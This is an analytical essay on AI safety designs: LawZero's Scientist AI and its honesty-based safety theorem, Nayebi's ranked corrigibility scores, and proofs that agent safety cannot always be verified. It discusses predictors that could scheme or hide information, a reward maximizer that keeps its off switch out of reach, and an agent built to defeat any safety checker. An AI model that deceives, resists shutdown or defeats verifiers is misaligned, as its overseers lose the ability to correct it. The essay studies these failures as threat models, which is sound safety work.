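When a neural network estimates the risk, operators also have to ask what that network's goal is, because a predictor with its own aims could rate dangerous actions as safe. The nonprofit LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI to avoid this problem. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency in terms of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world). The design is meant to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

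*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the current safety argument. It relies on two features of training, the first of which is how the data represent human statements. If a blogger writes that a bridge is safe, the training data record that the blogger wrote this, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the bridge is safe. The Predictor therefore learns to explain the lies and ambitions in human writing instead of imitating them.

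The second feature is that training never rewards or selects a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The Predictor may forecast those effects, but its training score depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior.

The main theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

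probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. If a disaster required 50 particular underestimates, and a random Predictor had an independent 10% chance of making each, the chance of it making all 50 would be 10^−50. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about which errors would lead to harm.

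The weak point is that a network's errors are seldom independent. A single bad habit, such as trusting anything that looks like routine maintenance, could cause all 50 underestimates, and the relevant probability would then be that of learning the habit. CoinRun agents learned the same unintended rule in all ten training runs. A defender of this design could answer that moving right led to reward in every CoinRun training level, while nothing in the design rewards overlooking danger. That difference is real, but it doesn't give a value for C.

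The theorem also measures safety against the best conclusions that the data support, which may be wrong. It doesn't cover mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, or agents built around the Predictor. The paper lists requirements for converting raw text into records of who said what but doesn't provide an algorithm for it, so as of July 2026 the safety case was for a design that still lacked an essential component.

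Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. A predictor can learn to answer the wrong question without having a goal. For example, when asked whether a bridge is safe, it might report whether an expert would call it safe. Separating "the expert said so" from "it is so" should help, because the Predictor has to handle both statements. But where nobody has observed the fact directly, the data may fit either reading of the question.

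Bengio and colleagues expect the factual reading to prevail because one fact can explain many people's reports. They describe this as a premise to test, and accept that they have only partly solved the problem. They add that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, since a Predictor hiding information would still have to make coordinated errors to cause a disaster. This argument addresses the fear of a scheming predictor better than the fear of one that shares the experts' blind spots, because the errors need no coordination if every expert would overlook the same danger.

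### Systems that accept correction

Operators who can't guarantee what goal a system has might still be able to guarantee that the system will let them correct it, a property called corrigibility. Ordinary reward maximizers lack this property. For example, a mouse that expects a reward of 0.82 for reaching the cheese, and 0 if somebody switches it off, gets more expected reward by keeping the switch out of reach. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposes a robot that treats its estimate of what people want as uncertain, which gives it a reason to let a person turn it off.

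Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first item and acting without approval scores −1, so acting loses 20 points. It can't gain on the second item, because acting without approval in this game means disabling the switch. The most it could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so the agent waits.

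Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent with suitable weights waits for approval, preserves its off switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. A corrigible agent can still do harm. For example, if a corner-seeking mouse waits for approval and its owner approves the route to the corner, the owner loses the cheese. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

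In practice, developers would have to train a network on the five scores. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times

planning error + 4 × model error.

Nayebi concludes that the remaining challenge is the ordinary one of data coverage and generalization, but the corner-seeking mouse failed at that challenge. The model error in this formula is the largest error across all possible situations, not the average error that developers usually measure. The planning error is small only if the trained agent comes close to maximizing the five scores once it is in use, and success in training can't establish that.

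A further theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, w the fourth weight, and M the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible weighted task score. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). One of those margins is always smaller than w, and M is more than 4w, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, compared with 99% for the mouse.

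The bound also weakens quickly over time. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the errors by about 1.1 billion. Giving obedience priority over the task may still be a good way to build agents, but this theorem guarantees almost nothing about agents that plan ahead.

### Agents that no checker can classify

An attacker might alter an agent after its developers have proved it corrigible, so Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary agent. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe will mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the program predicts.

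This is less damaging to verification than it sounds. Suppose a cautious verifier labels every agent unsafe unless it has a valid proof that the agent is safe. The contrary agent is labeled unsafe and then behaves safely. The label is wrong, but the only harm is that nobody deploys a useful agent.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* objects that restricting a checker to agents it can handle doesn't remove the problem, because someone must still decide which agents those are. The translated program shows one way to avoid that decision. Its author must supply a proof, and the checker rejects any program without one.

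Nayebi's remedy is to limit the check to a fixed number of steps. A verifier can then complete it in a reasonable computing time, and a developer can demonstrate the result without revealing the agent's weights. But the verifier needs a description of the environment as well as the agent, so the result is only as reliable as that description.
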